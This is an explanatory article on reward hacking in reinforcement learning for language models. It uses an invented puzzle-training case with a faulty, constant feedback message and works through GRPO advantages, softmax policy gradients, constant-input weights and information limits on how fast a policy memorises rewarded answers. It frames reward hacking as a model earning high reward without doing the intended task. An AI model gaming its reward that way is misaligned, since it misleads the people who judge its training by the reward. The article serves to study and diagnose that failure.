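# Reward hacking by memorisation: when a reinforcement-learning policy fits a fixed signal instead of learning from reward

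## Policies, prompts, rewards and auxiliary signals

In reinforcement learning, a trainer samples outputs from a model, gives each one a number called a reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The method has become a standard late stage in training large language models. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, which usually means that a model gets high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

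Suppose a team trains a language model on 1,000 logic puzzles. The model attempts a puzzle, receives a feedback message and answers again, and a program rewards the second answer if it is correct. Because of a fault in the feedback service, the message is always "Check your reasoning and answer again," whether the first attempt was right or wrong. Over several hundred training steps, the share of correct second answers rises from 20% to 80%, and the team, unaware of the fault, concludes that the model has learned to use feedback. The rise in reward is real, but the team's explanation is wrong, because a message that never varies carries no information about which answer fits which puzzle.

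This case is invented. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how it could arise. They trained a model in this two-attempt way and pointed out that the training objective stays well defined even if someone replaces the feedback with uninformative text, since the model might learn to ignore it. They did not test this. In their closest experiment, they replaced written critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves, a family of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, this made little difference to first-attempt accuracy under ordinary two-turn training. However, the model makes its first attempt before it receives the message, so the result reflects what it carried over into unaided answers and does not show how closely its second attempts followed the message.

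### One step of training

A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. A prompt is the part of the input that states the task, here the text of one puzzle. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces output y when it receives prompt x. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.

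The reward R(x, y) is a number that depends on the prompt and the output. In the puzzle case it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a feedback message c, the policy becomes π(y | x, c). The reward remains R(x, y) because Song and colleagues always evaluate the output against the original prompt, so the message can affect the reward only by changing the output.

Policy-gradient training repeats a cycle. The trainer picks a prompt x, samples one or more outputs y from the policy π, and obtains their rewards. For each output, it computes an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward on that prompt. It then updates the model's parameters using the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. The update moves the parameters in this direction when the advantage is positive and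 in the opposite direction when it is negative.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, restate the identity behind the method. For any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled output, the average of (R − b) times the gradient of log π(y | x) equals the gradient of the expected reward.

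### Four answers, one of them right

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the policy's own answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference model.

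Take one puzzle and four sampled answers, of which only the first is right. The mean reward is 1/4. For a group of G answers with k right ones, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here comes to √3/4, or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
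| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less so. In the simplest policy that Bay and Yearick consider, a single parameter sets the probability of a right answer through a logistic curve. If that probability is 25%, the four advantages combine into an update of 0.433, which raises the probability to about 25.8% at a learning rate of 0.1. Repeating such small steps over a few hundred visits to the same prompt can bring the probability close to 100%.

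If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With a success rate of 25%, this happens in about 32% of groups of four. It also happens whenever the policy always answers a puzzle correctly, whether it works out the answer or has memorised it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25. The difference between the two methods grows on hard prompts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If rewards are 0 or 1 and only one answer in such a group succeeds, that answer has an advantage of about 7.9 under GRPO and 0.98 under Dr. GRPO. Both methods give a lucky guess the same advantage as a sound derivation if both end in the right answer.

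In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies those marks. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name for a procedure that replaces a learned reward model with a verification function. The program may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or run tests on code. RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, while GRPO specifies how the trainer turns it into an update, so either can be used without the other. *Tulu 3* used RLVR with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model.

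A checker of this kind doesn't have to estimate quality as a learned judge does, but it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In the puzzle case, it compares two answers but has no access to how the policy reached its own, so it cannot detect whether the policy used the feedback message.

### Auxiliary, fixed and uninformative signals

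An auxiliary signal is any input that the policy receives besides the prompt, such as the feedback message or an image that accompanies a question. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes RLVR for models that take an image and a question, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Hints, memories, clocks and vectors of numbers are also auxiliary signals when a policy receives them as input.

A fixed signal is an auxiliary signal that is the same for every prompt, such as the sentence from the faulty feedback service or a single blank image shown with every question. Because c never changes, π(y | x, c) varies only with x. The policy can still read the puzzle and do anything it could have done without the message.

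A signal is uninformative if it is statistically independent of the prompts and their right answers, so that P(c | x, a) = P(c) for signal c, prompt x and right answer a. Every fixed signal meets this condition, since it has only one possible value. A varying signal can also meet it if, each time a prompt comes up, the trainer draws a new vector of random numbers or picks a photograph at random from an unrelated collection.

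A signal is not fixed if its arrival depends on the policy's answer, even when its wording never changes. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics problems with one generic message, "Try Again", and reported up to 14% better multi-turn accuracy than single-turn training gave. The message appeared only after a wrong answer, and a right answer ended the exchange, so the message showed that the last attempt, still visible in the input, was wrong. On a question with four options, this rules out one and raises the chance that a blind guess is right from one in four to one in three. The faulty service in the puzzle case sent its sentence after right and wrong attempts alike, so the sentence did not show whether an attempt had failed.

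A similar complication affects a control in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities, with no reward in the student's update. The student rewrites failed solutions using a critique and the reference answer. Replacing both with generic feedback lowered average accuracy by 1.46 points, compared with the full method's gain of 4.57 points over the baseline. Most of the improvement remained without problem-specific messages, although the student still rewrote only failed solutions. The ablation used one training seed. The result makes the puzzle team's mistake easier to understand, because it shows that a procedure built around feedback can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with the feedback's content.

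A random signal can act as a label for a puzzle if it is drawn once and reused. Suppose the trainer gives each of the 1,000 puzzles its own random 32-bit number and shows that number every time the puzzle returns. The numbers are drawn independently of the answers, but each one almost certainly identifies its puzzle, since ten bits are enough to tell about 1,000 items apart. A policy could learn to answer from the number alone, with the puzzle's text deleted. The number is therefore informative on the training set, though it is useless on a new puzzle with a new number. A sentence that is the same for all 1,000 puzzles cannot identify any of them, so a policy that stores answers one by one with such a fixed signal has to recognise each puzzle from the prompt itself.

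The labelling problem is well known in research on simulated control tasks and games. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "observational overfitting" for cases where an agent mistakenly links reward to spurious features in its observations. These features mislead the agent because they correlate with progress in training. The paper's main design holds the underlying dynamics constant and changes only the observations, but a further test on the video game CoinRun also lets the dynamics vary between levels. The evidence therefore applies to signals that stay attached to a prompt or a game level, and only indirectly to signals that never change.

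### Three ways for reward to rise

The puzzle team saw reward rise from 20% to 80% with a message that carried no information. There are three possible explanations, and all three may contribute to the rise in a single training run.

The policy may have learned from reward. In that case, it acquired a rule because the checker marked some answers right and others wrong, and the rule also earns reward on new prompts. For example, it might have learned to test every combination of liars and truth-tellers before answering. It would have learned this from the puzzles and the marks, without using the feedback message.

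A policy memorises when it stores the rewarded output for each training prompt without improving on fresh prompts, which come from the same source but were never used to train it. For example, the policy connects the wording of puzzle 17 with the answer "Anna is lying" and the wording of puzzle 18 with a different answer.

Elicitation is a gain from bringing out an ability the model already had, whatever the reward marked as right. Perhaps the model could solve most of the puzzles from the start when it wrote out its working, and training made it do so more often. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early hint of something similar. Reinforcement learning improved majority votes over several sampled answers but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right.

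In the cases at issue here, memorisation is driven by the reward rather than by a leak of answers from outside reinforcement learning. The advantage of +1.73 in the four-answer example raises the probability of the right answer to that puzzle, but it does not determine whether the change in parameters will also help with other puzzles. The same updates can produce either learning from reward or memorisation, which differ in what the policy acquires.

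Reward alone can drive a policy to store arbitrary answers if the network is large enough for the number of cases. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained an agent to uncover a masked picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and name the digit, with a reward of 1 for the right label. When they randomised the labels, performance on new pictures fell, but an agent with a larger network could still learn all 10,000 training pictures perfectly. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, a policy trained from one starting state learned random changes to the reward, but with 100 starting states it lacked the capacity to store them all. Neither task included a constant extra input.

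Language models show a similar gap between training reward and wider ability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to a growing share of training problems, up to 90%, with wrong ones. For a Llama model trained on mathematics, test performance suffered once half or more of the answers were wrong, but the training reward curves stayed nearly identical, so the reward alone would hardly have revealed the corruption. The wrong answers were the ones the model itself had given most often, so they were probably easier to fit than arbitrary ones.

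A policy that learns to always give the most common answer falls between these descriptions. If the answer to 40% of the puzzles is "Anna is lying", this policy scores 40% on the training puzzles and about 40% on fresh ones. By the definition above, it has learned a rule from reward, although the rule doesn't use the puzzle or the message.

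## How reward training fits a policy to a constant input

The best strategy for a policy that uses no information from the prompt is to always give the most common correct answer. In a simple model with four possible answers, reward can train the weights applied to a fixed signal only to favour that answer. The model's gradient is short enough to derive in full.

### The gradient on one prompt

Suppose every prompt is a multiple-choice question. For each option a, the policy computes a raw score θ(a), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

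p(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), summed over all options b

A higher logit makes its own option more probable and every other option less so. If θ(a) rises slightly, p(a) grows at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)), and the probability of any other option b shrinks at the rate p(a)p(b). The expected reward on the prompt is r̄ = Σ p(b)r(b). Putting both rates into this sum gives the gradient:

∂r̄/∂θ(a) = p(a)r(a) − p(a) Σ p(b)r(b) = p(a)(r(a) − r̄)

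The term r(a) − r̄ is the advantage of option a, with the policy's average reward as the baseline. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* to prove that repeated exact updates lead to the best option, with a reward shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For updates based on sampled answers, *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee to any constant learning rate.

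The factor p(a) matters as much as the reward. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, illustrated this with a toy model that had three answers, two of them equally good. When the updates were computed exactly, the good answer that was more probable at the start received larger updates and came to dominate. Geodesic expects similar behaviour from GRPO, which amounts to a sampled version of this gradient if it makes one update per batch and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

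### Weights that read a constant vector

Now let the policy receive a fixed signal in the form of a vector c. The logit of option a becomes

θ(a) = b(a) + w(a)·c

Here b(a) is an ordinary bias, a number the policy adds whatever the input. The policy also multiplies each entry of c by the matching weight in w(a) and sums the products. Since c never changes, each option's sum, w(a)·c, is the same on every prompt and so acts as an extra bias.

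By the chain rule, the gradient for w(a) is the gradient for the logit multiplied by c. Over a whole training set, the gradient for the logit is the average of p(a)(r(a) − r̄) across prompts. If f(a) is the share of prompts on which a is the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, this average comes to

p(a)(f(a) − Σ p(b)f(b))

The formula is the same as the one for a single prompt, with f(a) in place of the reward. It depends on how often each answer occurs, but not on which prompt each answer goes with.

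Take 1,000 prompts with the options A, B, C and D. A is right on 400 of them, and each of the others on 200. A uniform policy gives each option a probability of 25%, so its expected reward on every prompt is 0.25. On a given prompt, the right option's logit receives 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = +0.1875, and each wrong option's logit receives 0.25 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.0625. Averaging over the 1,000 prompts gives:

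| Option | Right on | From prompts where it is right | From prompts where it is wrong | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | +0.0750 | −0.0375 | +0.0375 |
| B, C or D (each) | 20% | +0.0375 | −0.0500 | −0.0125 |

Each update makes A more likely, until the policy almost always answers A and scores 40%. This is the best constant policy, meaning that it earns the most reward of any policy that gives the same output distribution on every prompt. No mixture of answers can beat it, because a constant policy's reward is an average of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, weighted by its probabilities.

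With a learning rate of 0.4 on the bias alone, exact updates raise the probability of A to 90% in about 170 steps, which gives an expected reward of 38%. A policy that initially strongly prefers another option learns more slowly at first. If it begins with 70% on B and 10% on each of the others, the gradient on A is 0.018, less than half its value under a uniform policy.

The length of the constant vector c also affects training speed. One step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate η and average gradient g changes b(a) by ηg and w(a) by ηgc. The change in w(a) moves the logit by ηg(c·c), where c·c is the squared length of c, so the logit moves by ηg(1 + c·c) in total. For a vector of nine ones, c·c is 9, so each update moves the combined bias ten times as far as it would with the ordinary bias alone. In the example, A then reaches 90% in about 17 steps instead of 170, even though the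 vector adds no information. The factor of ten applies to plain gradient ascent, and optimisers that rescale each parameter's step can give a different factor.

If each option is right on 250 prompts, every constant policy scores 25%. The average gradient is then zero at any policy that ignores the prompt, including the uniform one. Individual updates still fluctuate because the policy samples its answers. In Geodesic's simulations with two equally good answers, runs from the same starting point ended with very different preferences between them, and smaller batches with larger steps increased the spread. A policy trained on balanced options could likewise drift towards answering C most of the time, even though C is right no more often than the others. A strong preference for one option is therefore weak evidence that reward favoured it.

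### One row for every prompt

So far the policy hasn't read the prompt. The crudest way to let it do so is to give each prompt its own feature, an input that is 1 for that prompt and 0 for all others. The logit of option a on prompt i becomes

θ(a, i) = b(a) + w(a)·c + v(a, i)

The new weights v(a, i) form a lookup table with 1,000 rows and four columns, and only prompt i affects row i. Mei and colleagues give the gradient for a row in this kind of table as p(a)(r(a) − r̄) multiplied by how often the row comes up, which here is one time in a thousand.

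Each training prompt has its own row of logits, so each row is a separate learning problem with one right answer. Training raises the right option's logit in every row, and the total reward approaches 100%. This also happens when the four options are right equally often, and when the trainer replaces c with zeros. A new prompt has no trained row, so the policy relies on the bias shared across prompts. It then scores between 25% and 40%, depending on how far the bias has moved towards A, or 25% if the options are balanced.

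Unlike a lookup table, a real policy shares parameters across prompts. Two logic puzzles have words and structure in common, so an update on one also changes the outputs on the other. This can help the policy learn a general rule, but it can also make training on one prompt spoil the answer to another. The lookup table shows only that reward can reach its maximum without a general rule or interference between prompts. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes a related effect when answers share features. If each answer has its own logit, comparing the answer's reward with the average is enough to tell whether the logit will rise or fall, but with shared features it no longer is.

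The shared bias initially changes faster than the table entries. At the uniform policy, the average gradient on the bias for A is 0.0375, while the entry for A in any one row where A is right receives 0.1875/1,000, or 0.0001875. The bias gradient is 200 times as large because every prompt contributes to it. This suggests that the training curve first climbs towards 40% and goes higher only as the policy learns the individual rows.

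Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found this order in supervised learning, where the trainer shows the network the right output. Their networks first produced the average target output for every input, and only later produced different outputs for different inputs. They wrote the bias as a constant input of 1 alongside inputs with one feature per example, which closely matches the model here. This constant input made the networks learn the average response faster. The researchers proved the effect for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, and also observed it in image-recognition networks.

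The networks of Rubruck and colleagues also learned the constant response first when they had no bias terms but their inputs were correlated with one another. An element shared by every input can therefore act as the constant, and ordinary prompts share many elements, such as an instruction or answer format. Their experiments did not use reward or a pretrained language model, which may already solve much of the task before training starts, so the early plateau is plausible in RLVR but not established.

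### Reward above the best constant policy

When the signal is fixed, only differences between prompts can make the policy's output distribution vary. The policy can therefore get a higher expected training reward than the best constant policy only by using the prompt. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for a large neural network as well as for the lookup table.

The team whose faulty feedback service always sent the same sentence can use this limit as a quick check. If the most common answer is right on 40% of their puzzles, a training reward of 80% means that at least 40 percentage points depend on the policy reading the puzzles. Those points may still come from memorisation, learning from reward or elicitation. On mathematics problems with free-form numerical answers, the most common answer is usually right on a very small share, so almost any substantial reward will exceed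 the limit.

A reward below the limit is much less informative, because a policy that solves 20% of the multiple-choice prompts and guesses on the rest also scores 40%, the same as one that always answers A. Small samples make the comparison even less reliable. For a policy with a true success rate of 40%, the score on a batch of 128 independently drawn prompts has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so a single reading of 45% does not show that the policy has passed the limit.

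The argument also depends on the signal being truly fixed. A policy can also earn reward above the limit by using a random number that stays attached to the same prompt, or a clock that numbers the steps of a repeated episode.

### What happens when the constant is removed

A fixed signal can come to mark the training context, so that the policy behaves differently without it. In the example with the vector of nine ones, 17 updates raise the probability of A to 90%. Nine tenths of the change comes from w(a)·c and one tenth from the ordinary bias. Replacing c with zeros leaves only the bias's tenth, so the probability of A falls from 90% to about 32%, and the expected reward falls from 38% to 26%.

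If the puzzle team deletes the constant sentence from their trained model's inputs and accuracy falls, the test shows that the outputs depend on the sentence being present, but not that the sentence helped the policy decide which answer fits which prompt. The team could easily mistake the fall for proof that the model had been using feedback. In the example, removing an equally uninformative signal also lowered accuracy, by 12 points.

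How much of the trained behaviour remains after the constant input c is removed depends on where training stored the change. The entries in the lookup table don't depend on c, so removing it can have little effect on the training reward of a policy that has thoroughly memorised the prompts.

The closest experiment on language models is in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B to finish hard problems from the opening part of an existing solution. The models also improved on the same kind of task without the opening part, so the effects of reward training in a special context can extend beyond that context. However, the opening parts differed between problems and could exceed 12,000 tokens, so they were highly informative, unlike a fixed signal. The experiment did not test how a policy trained with one unchanging message behaves without it.

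### Training only a constant

In the four-option model, the constant enters at the last step and adds the same amount to a given logit on every prompt. In a deep network, it usually enters earlier, and later layers combine it with the prompt. The limit set by the best constant policy still holds, but the weights on the constant can now do more than encode answer frequencies. They can also change how the rest of the network processes each prompt.

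*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) used this by training a short series of vectors, placed before the input, while the language model's own weights stayed fixed. The vectors were the same for every input, and the training used example outputs rather than reward. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes how such vectors enter attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Each position takes a weighted average over the positions it can see, with weights that depend on its own content. The prefix adds the same vectors to every average, but their weights vary with the text at each position. The same constant prefix can therefore affect two prompts by different amounts.

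Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reward to train constants of this kind. They froze all of a model's weights and, after each layer, added a separate trainable vector to its internal state. Each vector was the same for every prompt. The model sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program gave a solution a reward of 1 if it contained the right answer inside a marked box. Sinii and colleagues report that the vectors added roughly 128,000 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 0.0016% of the total.

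The models were trained on either GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, or MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and tested on 500 separate problems from each. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for models trained and tested on the same collection. "Full" means reinforcement learning that updates all the model's weights.

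| Model | GSM8K: untrained | GSM8K: vectors only | GSM8K: full | MATH: untrained | MATH: vectors only | MATH: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 78.91 | 1.51 | 51.39 | 44.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 86.49 | 28.73 | 65.27 | 70.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 76.49 | 0.76 | 22.05 | 27.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 32.51 | 50.81 | 52.39 |

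The gains appear on problems outside the training set, so memorising training problems cannot explain them. Favouring one answer cannot explain them either, because no single number is correct for anything like 70% of GSM8K. The vectors must therefore have changed how the frozen network used each problem. Removing them restores the original model exactly, so Qwen2.5-1.5B drops from 73.84% back to 0.63% on GSM8K. Some of the largest gains may reflect formatting more than mathematics, because the reward requires a boxed answer and a raw model may not box its answers. That explanation is less persuasive for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already scored 66% and still gained 21 points.

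Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies skills that the model already has. Their argument depends on their working assumption that an added vector can only strengthen existing features, not create new ones. This is plausible because few parameters are trained, and because an analysis of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vectors trained on GSM8K found that the one at layer 30 pointed towards words such as "because" and "therefore".

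However, the vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full training in five of the eight comparisons above. LoRA, which trains small matrices whose effect depends on the input, narrowed all five gaps but did not close any. It remains unclear whether the missing points reflect new skills or existing ones that a single vector per layer cannot bring out. The experiments also covered only a narrow range of training settings.

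### Fixing the first words of an answer

Another way to add a constant input is to start every answer with the same text. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so an opening supplied from outside acts as an auxiliary signal for the rest of the answer. Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such openings in *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* to examine where the gains from RLVR come from. An opening such as "## Step 1" leads to a worked solution, while the first line of a Python function leads to a program.

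One study compared two methods for choosing how a model's answer begins. The first, Prefix Clustering, grouped the openings of the model's own answers, measured the average reward that a candidate from each group earned on the training problems, and used the best candidate on every test question. That opening was therefore a fixed signal chosen by reward. In the second, Prefix-RL, a small model of about a billion parameters wrote the first 32 tokens of each answer, and a larger frozen model completed it. Only the small model learned from the reward, and it could adapt the opening to each question, so the opening was not fixed.

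The published scores for the fixed opening come from a third-party summary, Papernotes' *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, and deserve some caution. They compare as follows for Qwen-7B on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Opening of the answer | MATH-500 | AIME | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 67.4 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 19.1 |
| One fixed opening | 59.4 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 29.4 |
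| Adapted to each question | 74.4 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 22.4 |

The fixed opening lowered the MATH-500 score by 8 points and raised the Minerva score by about 10. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stored at reduced precision, Papernotes reports that a fixed 16-token step-by-step opening added 15.2 points on AIME, a competition exam. That was nearly as much as the adapted openings, written for each question, which added 16.3 points and raised the score from 32.8 to 49.1. Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude from their results that at least some of the gains from RLVR come from a preference for better solution strategies.

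Other work on openings also suggests that the first tokens matter, though it does not isolate a constant. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues concentrated RLVR on the first tokens of each answer and reported gains over the standard method. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a model on as few as the first eight tokens of its own answers, without filtering them for correctness. This improved reasoning about as much as training on complete answers that had passed a correctness check. The procedure relies on different attempts at a problem often beginning in nearly the same way.

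Some constant inputs have little effect on performance. *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning* describes a toy experiment in which a simple learning algorithm used reward to choose among fixed prompt openings. Some of these gave the model a persona, such as Alan Turing or Marie Curie, but its accuracy on mathematics problems did not meaningfully depend on which one it received.

In the puzzle example, "Check your reasoning and answer again" could plausibly work better than a persona. If it prompts the model to write out its reasoning, and reward strengthens that response, accuracy will rise on new puzzles too. The message would then have helped, but the team would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned to use feedback.

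## How fast a policy can memorise its training prompts from reward

The puzzle team's reward rose from 20% to 80% over several hundred training steps. Whether memorisation could explain this depends on how many answers the policy has to store and how much each reward reveals about them. An episode is one sampled answer and its reward, and the information it carries limits how few episodes a policy needs to memorise a training set.

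### At most one bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reward of 1 or 0 settles one such question, whether the output was right, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is easy to predict. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

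In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh compares this with supervised learning, where the learner gains −log₂ p bits from seeing a right answer to which it had given probability p.

| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from being shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.64 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.29 |

Reward is least informative when the policy has the most to learn. This relationship reverses only once the policy gets more than half of its attempts right.

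### Storing 1,000 answers

Suppose there are 1,000 multiple-choice prompts with four options each, and each option is right on 250 of them. If nothing in the prompts helps to predict the answers, each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to store, and the whole set takes about 2,000 bits. Since an episode carries at most one bit, no learner can expect to store all the answers in fewer than about 2,000 episodes.

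A learner with perfect memory that rules out options one at a time comes close to this minimum. Its first guess is right a quarter of the time, and its second guess is right another quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases it makes a third guess, which settles the matter even if it is wrong, because only one option is left. The average number of guesses is

¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.25

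For 1,000 prompts this comes to 2,250 episodes. The total is above 2,000 because the first two guesses are more likely to fail than to succeed, so they yield less than one bit each. The first yields 0.81 bits, the second 0.92 and the third 1. Weighted by how often the learner needs each guess, these add up to the 2 bits required for each prompt: 0.81 + ¾ × 0.92 + ½ × 1.

Gradient training needs far more episodes because each reward changes the policy only slightly. After a wrong answer, the policy becomes a little less likely to repeat it but doesn't rule it out. For the one-parameter policy from the earlier GRPO example, with four answers per group and a learning rate of 0.1, raising the probability of a right answer from 25% to 90% takes about 110 visits to the prompt, or 440 episodes. That is nearly 200 times as many as the learner with perfect memory needs. A higher learning rate would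 shorten the process but give more weight to each lucky or unlucky sample. In a real network, interference between prompts would increase the number of episodes further.

The same calculation applies to the puzzle team. This simple policy takes about 80 visits to each puzzle to go from 20% to 80%, or about 625 training steps if each step covers 128 of the 1,000 puzzles. Memorisation is therefore fast enough to produce the team's curve, but the calculation doesn't show whether a language model would learn the puzzles this way.

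Suppose that a single rule gives the answer to every prompt, and that the learner starts with 1,024 equally plausible candidate rules. Finding the right one takes 10 bits. Each reward can be evidence for or against many candidates at once, whichever prompt it comes from, so the learner needs at least ten episodes, and perhaps a few more, whether the training set has 1,000 prompts or a million. Storing the answers separately would take 2,250 episodes for 1,000 prompts and 2.25 million for a million. A language model doesn't start with a list of candidates, and it may take much longer to find a usable rule than to memorise a few answers. However, the number of episodes needed to find the rule need not grow with the number of prompts, while the number needed to memorise the answers grows in proportion to it.

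This difference explains why memorisation of a large training set looks like slow, steady improvement. Each memorised answer raises training accuracy by at most a thousandth, and different prompts reach high success rates at different times, so overall accuracy climbs smoothly. A rule can raise accuracy on many prompts at once, but gradient training usually learns rules gradually too, so a smooth curve could come from either memorisation or rule learning. Varying the number of prompts and measuring how the learning time changes is a more informative test.

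### Waiting for the first right answer

When answers are open-ended, the policy has to produce the right answer by chance before reward can strengthen it. Until then, every answer sampled for the prompt in a GRPO group is wrong, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes an average of 1/p episodes, which is 100 at a success rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. In both cases, there is about a 37% chance of still having no success after that many episodes. With groups of eight answers, the policy needs an average of 13 groups at 1%, or 1,250 at 0.01%, to get one with a right answer. For a training set of 1,000 prompts at 0.01%, it would need about 10 million episodes just to get the first success on each prompt.

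A rare success causes a large update. Dwarkesh points out that training at low success rates therefore alternates between batches with almost no information and sudden spikes, which makes the gradient very noisy.

These waits assume that the success rate on a prompt stays constant until the first success. If training on easier prompts raises that rate, the first right answer comes sooner. A policy that only stored separate answers would not speed up, so a much shorter wait suggests that the policy has learned something that applies to several prompts, even if only the required answer format.

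Open-ended answers also take longer to find by elimination. If the answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers, storing it takes about 10 bits, but a learner with perfect memory needs about 500 guesses on average to find it. bledden's personal blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* considers the task of memorising a random value between 1 and N. It predicts that training with a right-or-wrong reward needs a number of episodes proportional to N, while supervised training needs a constant number. The post reports that 60 training runs across three learning methods supported this prediction.

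How fast a policy can memorise depends on how many candidates the feedback rules out, as well as on how many bits it can carry. A reply of "too high" or "too low" is also limited to about one bit, but it would let a learner halve the range each time and find one of 1,000 numbers in about ten guesses. A right-or-wrong reward usually rules out only one candidate per guess.

Dwarkesh suggests that RLVR often seems to bring out abilities a model already has because reward carries little information when success rates are low. A policy rarely samples a complex general strategy, so reward seldom strengthens it. Simple responses that match a problem to a familiar pattern appear more often and can take over. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits memorisation well, since reward can easily reinforce an answer that the policy already gives occasionally.

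### Bits per token and room for memorisation

A policy usually receives its reward only at the end of an episode, so a long answer spreads the single bit over many tokens. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the information per token. For the first generation of reasoning models, he assumed episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, based on published figures for DeepSeek-R1, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed that a model would write about a million tokens, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. He estimated that predicting the next token of ordinary text provides about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

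Ord's estimate assumes a single pass-or-fail reward, which carries a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. He stresses that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Rewards for partial success could carry more information, and a bit about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment.

Longer answers use more tokens per episode but don't increase the number of bits the policy has to memorise. The learner with perfect memory would use 22.5 million tokens over its 2,250 episodes if each took 10,000 tokens, and 2.25 billion if each took a million.

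Even at one bit per episode, a normal training run can carry enough information for a policy to memorise the answers. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes this kind of calculation for a different purpose. One of its runs sampled 32 answers for each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which allows at most 320,000 bits. The answers to 10,000 questions with four equally likely options would take only 20,000 bits, and 10,000 whole numbers below 1,000 would take about 100,000.

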